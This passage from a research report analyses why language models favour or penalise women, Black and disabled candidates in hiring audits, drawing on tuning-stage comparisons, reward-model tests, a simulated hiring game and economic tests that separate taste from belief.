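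A language model's training text includes a great deal about bias in hiring and promotion, so the model could plausibly learn a similar correction. Tuned models favour women more when the résumé includes a work history, which fits this account because a work history reflects earlier employers' judgements.

The disability results fit the hurdle argument badly. Disabled applicants fare worst in the human benchmark, so a disabled candidate with an ordinary career has presumably overcome the most. A model that corrected for hurdles should give disabled candidates the largest bonus, yet the tuned models penalise them on average. The argument could still hold if the models also have a believed mean for disabled people that is low enough to cancel the bonus. But with a separate mean and a separate hurdle for each group, the argument could fit any pattern of tilts. Testing it requires varying the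 size of the hurdle while keeping the group the same.

### Whether the tilt follows the make-up of occupations

Comparing occupations is a rough version of that test. If a model infers who is suited to a job from who usually holds it, women should do best in mostly female occupations. They should do best in mostly male ones if the model corrects for the hurdles women face and those hurdles are highest where women are rare. A fixed taste, or a fixed belief about women in general, would favour women equally in every occupation.

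In their audit of 177 US occupations, Wang and colleagues ranked the occupations by each group's share of workers. Their regression let each tilt vary with this rank and with the occupation's wage and size. The table gives the resulting log discrimination ratios at the two ends of the ranking, for an occupation of average wage and size.

| Candidate | Base models, lowest share → highest share | Tuned models, lowest share → highest share |
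|---|---|---|
| Female | −0.001 → +0.052 | +0.100 → +0.139 |
| Black | +0.010 → +0.026 | +0.063 → +0.096 |
| Disabled | −0.034 → −0.036 | −0.037 → −0.095 |

Base models behave as the composition account predicts for women. They show no advantage for women in the most male occupations and an advantage of about 5 per cent in the most female ones, a statistically significant difference of 0.053. This suggests that training on text alone leads models to associate gender with occupation, and that this association affects their choices.

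In the tuned models the slope is 0.038 and not significant, but this doesn't show that tuning removed the association. The 95 per cent confidence interval, about −0.01 to +0.09, easily includes the base models' slope, and the matched pairs show no significant change. Tuning did clearly raise the overall preference for women. Even in the occupations where women are rarest, tuned models choose them 11 per cent more often than otherwise identical men. Inference from the make-up of occupations could not explain this overall preference, though it could explain some of the variation around it.

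The interval also allows at most a small hurdle effect that is strongest where women are rare, since such an effect would make the slope negative. However, women's share of an occupation is an imperfect measure of the obstacles they face in it. In tuned models the advantage for women also grows with pay, by 0.023 for each standard deviation in the logarithm of the hourly wage, and the matched pairs show that this gradient came from tuning. The gradient is consistent with a correction for hurdles, if those are highest in well-paid work, but it is equally consistent with tuning examples that mostly concern women in professional jobs. For Black candidates the wage gradient is smaller and of borderline significance, and their share of the occupation makes no significant difference in either kind of model.

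The disability result does not fit the composition account. The tuned models' penalty for disability is greatest in occupations where disabled workers are most common, at about 9 per cent, compared with a penalty of 4 per cent where they are rarest. If models treated a large share of disabled workers as evidence that disabled people can do the job, the penalty would be smaller in those occupations. One possible explanation is that these occupations involve tasks for which a model treats disability as a greater obstacle. The measure of disabled workers' share is also coarse, because US statistics report disability only for broad occupational categories, so the researchers assigned each category's figure to all the detailed occupations within it.

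A second large experiment found a much clearer link to occupation and no general tilt towards women. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, grew out of a project that Elass preregistered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). The project uses language models both to write résumés and to screen them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the main experiment used six models to produce 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers assigned the job seeker's gender at random. They then separated the effect of how the models worded the résumés from the effect of how models later judged them.

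The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero. Commenting on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains that the models penalised both women and men in occupations where their gender is the minority. The gap reached about 2.7 per cent of the score in the most segregated occupations. A female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen in occupations where women hold fewer than a tenth of the jobs.

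This is the pattern we should expect from statistical discrimination based on the make-up of occupations, and it is closer to the behavior of the base models in Wang and colleagues' audit than to that of the tuned ones. The amount of information in the résumés may explain part of the difference. The candidates in the 177-occupation audit have dated jobs and descriptions matched to measured skills. In the *PNAS* study, the models had to invent much of the résumé, and Bot Mutiny reports that giving them more specific education and experience reduced some of the gender differences in what they wrote. In the Phelps model, too, the group matters less as information about the person improves. But more detail did not eliminate every difference in how models assessed the candidates, and the results varied by model and by whether a name or an explicit statement conveyed gender. The choice of models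 could therefore also explain the disagreement.

A model's tilt can match women's actual share of each occupation and still reflect an inaccurate belief about ability. Few plumbers are women because of who trained, who applied and whom employers turned away. Their small share is weak evidence about whether a woman with a plumber's qualifications and ten years' experience is a worse plumber than a man with the same record. By the hurdle argument, she may be a better one.

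Pay advice provides another check on whether a single belief about ability drives the tilt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the same résumé, the model it tested rated women as more qualified and was more willing to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them. If the rating reflects higher expected ability, and pay follows expected ability as in the Phelps model, the recommended pay should be higher too. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) also found that when the prompt stated the candidate's gender, models recommended $2,408 more on average for men, with higher pay for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. The pay advice may instead be a forecast of what the market pays women, which would be consistent with statistical discrimination, but then a belief about ability could not explain both the higher ratings and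 the lower pay.

Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models chose female names more often across a range of professions when they compared two candidates, but gave men and women nearly equal ratings when they judged résumés one at a time. If the models chose women because they believed women were more able, they should also have rated women higher individually. The result weakens the belief account but doesn't refute it, because ratings can hide a slight difference.

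### Group beliefs learned from experience

Unlike these results, a hiring game with invented groups shows a belief forming, or at least behaviour that looks like it. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the game from psychological research on people. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had argued that people can arrive at false stereotypes without prejudice or faulty reasoning, simply because they stop trying alternatives once something works.

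In the game, a model acts as a hiring consultant in fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It fills 40 vacancies one after another, drawn from 20 occupations that include lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. Each vacancy has one applicant from each village, and the model knows only which village each comes from. After each choice, it learns whether the applicant was a good fit and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, regardless of village.

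The researchers measured how far each village ended up in its own set of jobs, which they call stratification. The models stratified more than human players did and more than random assignment would. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 stratified most in a later version with 15 models.

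A little arithmetic shows how a sensible learner could end up there. Suppose the consultant starts with no information and estimates a village's success rate in a type of job as

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}.$$

The consultant's estimate of the success rate starts at 1/2 for every village. If the consultant tries a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, as nine in ten do, the estimate for Tufa doctors rises to 2/3 and the others stay at 1/2. A consultant who always picks the highest estimate then hires another Tufa doctor. After ten Tufa doctors and nine successes, their estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, and the estimate for the untried villages is still 1/2. The consultant now falsely believes Tufa doctors are better, and nothing in the game will correct that belief. It doesn't lower the consultant's score either, since any other applicant would have done equally well.

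If success is rare, the same rule means that the first Tufa doctor probably fails, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the consultant tries another village. Wu and colleagues found that lowering the success rate to 10 per cent reduced stratification, and GPT-4o came close to random assignment. When they instead set each job's success rate to GPT-4o's estimate for the general population, which ranged from 6 to 87 per cent, much of the stratification returned. Onuchic describes a similar contrast in a theoretical model by Arjada Bardhi and co-authors. A slight initial preference for one worker soon corrects itself if employers learn mainly from rare successes. If they learn mainly from rare failures, the favoured worker keeps the job until they fail, and an almost equal rival may never get a chance.

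Two variations support the idea that the models failed to explore. In one, the mayor of Toma City paid a bonus for variety of 1/(n + 1), where n was the number of people from the candidate's village whom the model had already hired for that sector. Almost all the models then spread their choices more evenly than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. Telling the models to be fair worked far less well. In the other variation, models placed refugees from real but very small peoples, about whom they had no stable prior preferences, in Canadian cities. When the prompt also gave each person's age and education, the stratification index fell by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 when it gave hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. The models relied less on group membership when they had more relevant information, much as the Phelps model predicts for an employer who gets a better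 signal.

Still, the game does not prove that the models formed beliefs about the villages, because repeating whatever earned a point last time would produce much the same choices. Stratification also does not imply an overall preference for one group, since a model can send Tufa to medicine and Reku to cleaning while hiring equal numbers of both.

The game has a more basic limitation as an explanation of the tilts towards real groups. Its biases arise over 40 decisions with feedback, and the jobs each village ends up in vary from run to run. In the audits, a model judges each pair separately and never learns how a candidate turned out, yet all 20 tuned models in the largest audit favour women. Chance early experience does not explain why so many models lean the same way, so the cause must be something they share, whether the text they learned from, the methods of tuning or the judgements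 of raters. The game does show that a model can develop a group bias without copying a human prejudice.

The two kinds of bias could also combine. An employer might let a model screen applicants for months and tell it how each hire performed. The model would first choose candidates from the group it already favours. If most hires work out, as they do in Toma City, good results for that group would accumulate while the model learned little about the others. A slight initial preference could then become a strong one, even if the groups were equally able and the initial preference came from tuning.

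## Overcorrection during tuning

Overcorrection is a tilt that arises when training meant to remove a bias pushes past equal treatment. The term describes the tilt's origin in training, and group membership can then enter the model's decisions through either a taste or a belief. Tuning might give a model a fixed preference for women, which would work as a taste, or teach it that a woman has probably overcome more than a man with the same record, which would work as a belief. Finding that tuning produced a tilt therefore does not show whether the tilt is statistical discrimination.

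Overcorrection requires an initial bias, training meant to reduce it, and a resulting bias in the opposite direction. If tuning instead enlarges a bias the base model already had, or creates one by accident, the model's choices may look the same, but the cause is not overcorrection.

### How tuning can overshoot

Overcorrection can first arise from the supervised examples. Some pair a request that invites prejudice with an answer that declines or argues for equal treatment. These examples may not involve hiring, so the model has to generalize from quite different conversations to job applicants. If the examples often contain objections to slights against women but rarely to slights against men, they push the model in only one direction.

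Raters can push a model in the same direction during preference tuning if they mark down an answer that passes over a Black candidate more readily than one that passes over a white candidate. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that there is little information about who labels most of the data, apart from some documentation of open datasets and general surveys of crowd workers. Developers often use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much raters would like them. They may also write principles, such as a rule against discriminatory answers, and have a model judge answers by them.

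A standard result about reinforcement learning shows why such a push need not stop at equality. Developers adjust the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength *c* for moving away from its starting point. Let *R* be the reward for choosing a given candidate. For a woman and a man with equal qualifications, the best solution is

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{woman})}{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{man})} = \log\frac{P_{\text{start}}(\text{woman})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{man})} + \frac{R_{\text{woman}} - R_{\text{man}}}{c}.$$

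Suppose the model starts with a slight tilt towards men, with log odds of −0.05, and *c* is 0.1. If both choices earn the same reward, the original tilt remains. If choosing the woman earns 0.005 more, the tilt disappears. If it earns 0.02 more, the log odds end at +0.15. Removing the tilt this way requires a reward difference of exactly the right size, and any larger difference tilts the model towards women. The result is the same whether the raters like women better or think they are more able.

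Google has acknowledged one case of overcorrection. In February 2024, it stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people after users asked for historical figures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, and got racially diverse ones. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Developers can therefore overcorrect, but a fault in picture generation is weak evidence about how text models pick job applicants.

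### Before and after tuning

The most direct evidence on hiring comes from the ten matched pairs in the 177-occupation audit by Wang and colleagues. Tuning raised the coefficient for women by 396 per cent, the coefficient for Black candidates by 413 per cent, and the disability penalty by 152 per cent. These percentages are large partly because the starting values are tiny. When a man and a woman are otherwise equal candidates, the base models pick the woman about 50.6 per cent of the time, and the tuned models pick her about 53.2 per cent of the time.

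The two models in a pair normally share their architecture and original training, so Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning. The match is sometimes imperfect, as with Llama 3.3 70B, whose base model is Llama 3.1 70B. More importantly, each comparison covers all the changes between the base model and the finished product, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

The results also fit the definition of overcorrection poorly. In this experiment, the base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates on average, so tuning did not reverse a bias against them. Developers may have been correcting biases that appear in other tasks, with a side effect on hiring, but that is a looser claim than that they corrected a hiring bias too far.

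A second comparison of base and tuned models found smaller and less uniform shifts. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten developers on 76 mostly graduate occupations in *Monocultural Biases*. They gave each model a vacancy and two short career profiles and had it choose whom to interview. Names signalled race and gender, and the year of graduation signalled age. Tuning raised the callback rate by 1.5 percentage points for Black candidates and 1.1 points for women, and lowered it by 3.6 points for candidates over 40.

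Two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, account for most of the shift on race, and without them the average shift is close to zero. Their base versions chose Black candidates 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than white ones. After tuning, the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0 points, so tuning seems to have corrected them by about the right amount. However, the base versions gave little or no weight to the candidates' skills and had to answer with a candidate's name, so they may have preferred names that were more common in their training text. The gender shift also depends partly on one model, Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the average shift is 0.5 points.

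*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports a reversal in racial preference between generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than identical applicants with Black names. It gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs and favoured the white name in 953 of them. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no detectable gap. One of these four, GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, also showed no detectable gender gap. The researchers suggest that tuning first overshot and then moved towards neutrality as methods improved.

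That story rests on very few models. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only one from 2023, and it had already been tuned, so its tilt towards white names does not show how a base model would behave. The audit includes no base models, and developers changed much besides tuning between 2023 and 2026. The evidence for a return to neutrality is no stronger. GLM-5.1, another recent model, still favours Black names by 1.6 points, and two Llama models released four months apart in 2024 differ by almost three points. Models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which the audit presents as a sign of a common cause. But Claude 3 Haiku, which favours women most, shows no detectable gap on race.

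### When choices become less random

The matched-pair percentages have a statistical weakness as well, because every coefficient in a logit depends on how random the choices are. If a model gives an attribute a weight *a* and adds random noise of size *s* when it compares candidates, the coefficient for that attribute is

$$\beta = \frac{a}{s}.$$

If tuning cuts the noise to a quarter of its previous level and doesn't change any of the weights, all the coefficients quadruple, including the one for gender. Women would then be chosen over equally qualified men more often, although gender would matter no more relative to education than before.

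Tuned models choose less randomly than base models in Wang and colleagues' audit. They score 0.29 on a common measure of how well a logit fits, while the base models score about 0, no better than chance. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that tuned models' ratings of how toxic a text is also varied far less than those of their base versions. But their average error grew, from 0.009 to 0.098 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so tuning did more than reduce noise in that task.

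If lower noise alone explained the hiring results, every coefficient would grow by the same factor. The table gives the factors for the ten matched pairs, calculated for this report from the coefficients that Wang and colleagues published.

| Attribute | Base | Tuned | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, per year | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 4.5 |
| Work experience, per year | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 4.3 |
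| General skills, per standard deviation | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 4.1 |
| Grade average, per standard deviation | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 3.4 |
| Female | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 |

The coefficients for women and Black candidates grew only a little faster than the one for education. The coefficient for women reached 0.126. It would have reached 0.085 if it had grown by the same factor as the coefficient for technology skills, and 0.115 if it had grown by the same factor as the one for education. Roughly 60 to 90 per cent of its rise could therefore come from whatever made the models respond more strongly to everything in the file.

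As the earlier comparison showed, tuning barely changed the advantage of being a woman or being Black when measured in years of education, and it reduced the disability penalty. Measured in standard deviations of grade average, the advantage rose from 0.18 to 0.25 for women and from 0.13 to 0.19 for Black candidates, while the disability penalty fell from 0.24 to 0.18. The advantage for women therefore grew by about a tenth relative to education but by about 40 per cent relative to grades.

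The base models' coefficients are too imprecise to settle which is closer to the truth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for women runs from 0.017 to 0.034, which means that the true growth factor could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 7. The rise relative to education is well within the margin of error, and the rise relative to grades is slightly more than two standard errors. For disability the growth factor is probably between 1.9 and 3.3, below the estimates for all five qualifications. (These ranges treat the errors in the base and tuned estimates as independent, which is an approximation.)

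Bone and colleagues' data also suggest that tuning increased the influence of qualifications more than that of demographics. On average, qualifications alone explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in the base models' callback rates and 16.5 per cent in the tuned models'. The share that demographic traits explained rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 per cent.

Because coefficients grew generally, the matched pairs are weaker evidence of overcorrection. There may be a specific push towards women and Black candidates, but it would be much smaller than the fivefold increase suggests.

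### Separate stages of tuning

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases its Olmo models at each stage of tuning, so researchers can see when a demographic preference changes. After supervised examples and preference tuning, the models go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage. The table gives the demographic effects in percentage points. Its last column gives the coefficient on how well a candidate's skills match the vacancy.

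| Stage | Black | Female | Over 40 | Skill match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +2.0 | +2.6 | −5.1 | 1.30 |
| After supervised examples | −0.4 | +2.6 | −10.1 | 1.94 |
| After preference tuning | −0.2 | +2.3 | −9.4 | 2.27 |
| Final model | −0.1 | +2.4 | −9.3 | 2.38 |

Almost all the change in demographic preferences comes from training on supervised examples, and preference tuning adds very little. Tuning removed a small preference for Black candidates, which is the opposite of what overcorrection would produce. By the end of tuning, the penalty for older candidates had grown by about 80 per cent, but so had the weight on matching skills.

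Wang and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 at this size and found that tuning increased the effect of a Black label, within the model's internal processing, in favour of selection. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the earlier conjecture that tuning teaches a model to favour Black candidates when a file states race, and not when only a name implies it.

Tuning had a clearer effect on gender in a storytelling experiment. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. The odds that the main character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times in the final model. If half the base model's main characters were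 women, about 76 per cent of the final model's would be.

Gadhia and colleagues report more women across occupations after tuning. Lower randomness alone would not easily explain this, since it should make secretaries more often women and carpenters more often men. The old stereotypes remained, and carpenters were still almost always men. But the largest increase, from the base model to the first tuned one, coincides with a change of prompt. The base model had to continue the opening of a story, while the tuned versions were told to write a story. The later increases are within the margin of error.

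How often women appear in the supervised examples does not explain the shift. Words that refer to women are only 7.7 per cent more common in them than words that refer to men, and where the examples mention the selected occupations, the person is usually a man. If these examples caused the shift, they did so through what a model learns from them about women.

The data used in a tuning stage also matters more than which stage it is. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a non-demographic preference, for harmless options, through two versions of Olmo. The version tuned for conversation acquired this preference mainly during preference tuning, while the version tuned for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring it. The conversational version's preference data compared ways of treating a user, and the reasoning version's compared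 strong and weak reasoning. Therefore, even if preference tuning does not change demographic tilts in hiring decisions in one model, it may do so in a model tuned on different preference data.

Tuning seems to change hiring choices much more easily than stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models of up to 13 billion parameters. It measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence with the stereotype reversed. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, this preference formed within the first 7 per cent of the original training and then stayed roughly level, including during supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

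This is compatible with the matched-pair results, because assigning a probability to a sentence and choosing a candidate are different behaviours. Tuning probably leaves the model's associations in place and changes how it answers questions about people. The result is evidence against the simpler explanation that tuning reverses the model's stereotypes and that this reversal produces the hiring preference.

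### What reward models favour

Overcorrection through preference tuning would be more plausible if reward models favoured women and Black people, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one that reversed the stereotype. The leading models scored the reversed sentence higher for race and religion, but the stereotyped one higher for gender and occupation. In a separate test that changed only the pronoun, the models differed in which gender they favoured. Such reward models might help explain a tilt towards Black candidates, but they are a poor explanation for the larger tilt towards women, which appeared in all 20 tuned models in Wang and colleagues' audit.

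Other tests found the opposite of overcorrection in some reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that reward models for images tend to favour dominant groups over minorities.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that demographic gaps can grow during tuning without any attempt at correction. The researchers trained a small Qwen base model on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated demographic groups almost alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a widely used reward model then made its answers more helpful, but it also made the model's yes-or-no decisions in cases such as loan applications depend more on the race and gender in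 the prompt.

Demir and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. That difference does not by itself affect what the language model learns, because the training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that applies to all of them cancels out. The language model learns to treat groups differently when the reward model scores different kinds of answer higher for each group, for instance a warm tone for one and a direct list for another.

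Because the researchers controlled the starting point and the reward, this is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished products. It supports an alternative to the overcorrection theory, that the gap is an accidental by-product of rewarding helpfulness. The published results measure the size of the gap in decisions but not which group benefits, so they can't explain why hiring models tend to favour women.

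### The disability penalty

Tuned models choose disabled candidates less often on average, although training that overshoots in favour of disadvantaged groups should help these candidates too. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in Olmo 3's supervised examples. They used a language model to classify the 110,295 examples that deal with safety, about 5 per cent of the total, and checked samples of its classifications against human labels.

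Disability appears in 4.6 per cent of these examples, compared with 5.1 per cent for race and 5.8 per cent for gender. The gap widens in examples about how people in a group are or should be treated, where disability is 33 per cent less common than race and 22 per cent less common than gender. In examples that argue for a group's equal standing, disability is 40 per cent less common than race and 34 per cent less common than gender.

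The researchers also changed one demographic label in a résumé, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate at each layer. At the last layer, tuning had shifted the label's effect by +0.440 for Black, +0.267 for female and −0.083 for disabled. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disabled was positive (+0.049) but still the smallest of the three.

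Neither result establishes a cause. The last layer feeds almost directly into the answer, so measuring there is largely the same as measuring the model's behaviour. The internal shifts also share a weakness with the logit coefficients, since both will be larger for every label if a model responds more strongly to everything. The data comparison covers three groups in one family of models and leaves out the preference data. Retraining Olmo with more examples about disability would be a direct test.

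The shortage of examples also can't fully explain the result. Fewer arguments for equality could explain why tuning helped disabled candidates less than others, but not why it harmed them. Something else must push the coefficient down, and the general growth in coefficients is an obvious possible cause. The base models already penalised disability by 0.0345. If tuning had multiplied that penalty by the same factor as the coefficients on qualifications, it would now be between 0.116 and 0.156. It is 0.087, so something offset part of the growth.

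On this calculation, tuning moved the log odds in favour of disabled candidates by 0.03 to 0.07, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for women and 0.01 to 0.03 for Black candidates. These estimates are rough and assume that the base models' weak responses reflect real weights obscured by noise, but they do not suggest that tuning helped disabled candidates least. Their case might be better described as *incomplete* correction, in which tuning reduced the weight on disability relative to qualifications but left a penalty that became more visible as the models' choices became less random.

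The original penalty may come from the text that models learn from. Wang and colleagues point out that US law banned discrimination by race and sex in 1964 but gave disabled workers comparable protection only in 1990. The usual norm for race and gender is identical treatment, while disability law also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, which some may see as a cost. A model trained on text that reflects this view could treat disability as a sign of extra expense. That would be statistical discrimination, whether or not the belief about cost is accurate.

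The results for older candidates are also hard to explain as overcorrection. Age discrimination is a familiar form of bias too, but tuning made eight of the ten models in Bone and colleagues' experiment less favourable to people over 40. This could be because each profile lists a single job title, so someone who graduated 25 years ago can look slower to advance than a recent graduate with the same title.

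## Tests that separate tastes from beliefs

Economists have several tests for whether a person favours a group for its own sake or because they expect its members to perform better. Most assume that employers' beliefs about groups are correct, so a researcher can mistake a false belief for a taste.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2025) surveyed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether discrimination was taste-based or statistical. Only seven of the 105, or 6.7 per cent, tested whether the beliefs involved were inaccurate.

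### One tilt, many causes

Take the employer in the Phelps model, who combines a believed group mean, *m*, with a signal of reliability *r*. Suppose the employer hires anyone whose estimated ability reaches a threshold *u*. An employer with a taste against a group sets a higher *u* for its members. The lowest signal that gets a candidate hired is then

$$s^* = \frac{u - (1-r)\,m}{r}.$$

If the believed mean for group A is 5, the threshold is 6 and the reliability is 0.8, A candidates need a signal of 6.25. The table, which extends an example by Bohren and colleagues, shows five employers who would each require a signal of 6.75 from B candidates.

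| The employer's motive | Believed mean of B | Threshold for B | Believed reliability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste against B | 5 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Taste against B and low opinion of B | 4 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Low opinion of B | 3 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Very low opinion of B, partly offset by a taste for B | 2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Distrust of B's signals | 5 | 6.0 | 0.57 |

Bohren and colleagues call the full set of such combinations an isodiscrimination curve, after the indifference curves that join bundles of goods a consumer likes equally. A correspondence experiment can at best identify an employer's curve, but not the employer's position on it.

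Now suppose B's real mean is 5 and the employer wrongly believes it is 3. A researcher who assumes the employer's beliefs are accurate will put 5 into the formula, get a threshold of 6.4 and report a taste against B that does not exist. A researcher could make the same mistake in the other direction with a language model that favours women, by reporting a taste for women that does not exist.

### A hiring experiment with known answers

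To see how often this matters, Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment with workers whose ability they knew. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 workers' profiles, which listed gender, country and age among trivia such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each of that worker's correct answers, and the rules made it best to state the maximum honestly. An employer who cared only about money would therefore offer about one cent for each correct answer they expected, which puts wages, scores and beliefs on one scale.

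| Gap | Wage offers, in cents | Actual scores | Scores employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Indians minus Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |

Indian workers got higher wage offers despite slightly lower scores. Employers expected them to score 2.72 points higher, and this false belief more than explains the wage gap. What remains suggests a slight taste against Indians, whereas a comparison of only wages and actual scores would suggest a taste for them. Employers also underestimated how much the men in this sample outscored the women, which explains most of why the gender wage gap was so much smaller than the score gap. Without data on beliefs, that difference would look like a taste against men.

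The researchers then told employers the true averages and had them value ten more profiles. The premium for Indians fell by half, while the penalty for women grew by 0.64 cents, although only marginally significantly. Correcting a false belief can therefore widen a gap as well as narrow it. Bohren and colleagues also use the correction to separate honest mistakes from beliefs that serve as an excuse for dislike, since employers who wanted an excuse should ignore it. They did not measure beliefs again afterwards, and some employers may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

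### More information about ability

Supplying more signals about each candidate can also help find an employer's place on the curve. An employer who relies on a belief about the group needs it less as evidence about the person accumulates, while one with a taste applies the higher threshold however much they know. For three of the employers above, the table shows the difference between the average signals that B and A candidates need when the employer sees one signal, two, ten or an unlimited number.

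| Signals seen | Taste only | Some of each | Low opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Bohren and colleagues prove that two points on this path are enough to work out the taste. But they can't be used to tell whether the belief is a low opinion of the group or distrust of its signals, because both can fade along the same path.

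The added signals must be of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. If a researcher adds a test score to a degree, the employer may think the test is more informative about one group than the other, and the gap can then change for reasons unrelated to taste. JobFair restored more and more of a résumé and treated a stable gender gap as a sign of taste, but the restored text contained different kinds of facts, so the proof does not apply to this experiment.

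Even with signals of the same kind, the test cannot distinguish a taste from a belief that past ratings were biased, which is the belief that best explains why a model might favour women and Black candidates. Suppose a model assumes that past managers marked women down by *h* points. Adding more managers' ratings does not correct for this, because the model assumes that every rating is too low by *h*. As ratings accumulate, the woman's advantage approaches *h* and stays there, as an advantage caused by a taste would. Bohren and colleagues mention beliefs of this type in a footnote but leave them out of their analysis. To rule them out, a researcher would need signals that no person had judged, such as a count of finished work.

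### Returns to the same qualification

A returns test compares how much the same improvement in qualifications helps candidates from each group. In the Phelps model, a belief that women are more able on average gives them the same advantage at every level of qualification, and so does a constant taste in their favor. A belief that women's records are more reliable makes the same improvement help women more, but so does a taste that grows with qualifications. Unequal returns can therefore rule out a constant taste or a belief only about average ability, but they can't show whether taste or belief is the cause.

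Wang and colleagues ran this test on their 20 tuned models. For a white, non-disabled man, one standard deviation more general skill adds 0.192 to the log odds of selection. It adds a further 0.129 for women, 0.118 for Black candidates and 0.138 for disabled candidates. A year of work experience adds 0.021 more for women and 0.009 more for Black candidates, but 0.008 less for disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues liken this to human evaluators who infer more ability from the same credentials when the person comes from a disadvantaged group.

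The parallel is only approximate. If the models treated these groups' records as more reliable or harder won, they should also give more weight to grades, and they don't for any of the three groups. Disabled candidates get the largest premium on skill and still lose on average. The estimated premium also depends partly on whether a group does better in pairs where both candidates are highly skilled. If the researchers standardised skill across all 177 occupations, those pairs come mostly from skilled occupations, and some of the premium may reflect the job instead of the person.

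It is also unclear whether tuning did much to create the premium. In the ten matched pairs, tuning raised the extra return to skill for women from 0.031 to 0.112, and the return for a white, non-disabled man from 0.036 to 0.171. The extra return was therefore 86 per cent of the ordinary one before tuning and 66 per cent after it. The base models' figures are too noisy to establish that this percentage really fell, but there is no sign that tuning increased the premium by more than it increased attention to skill in general.

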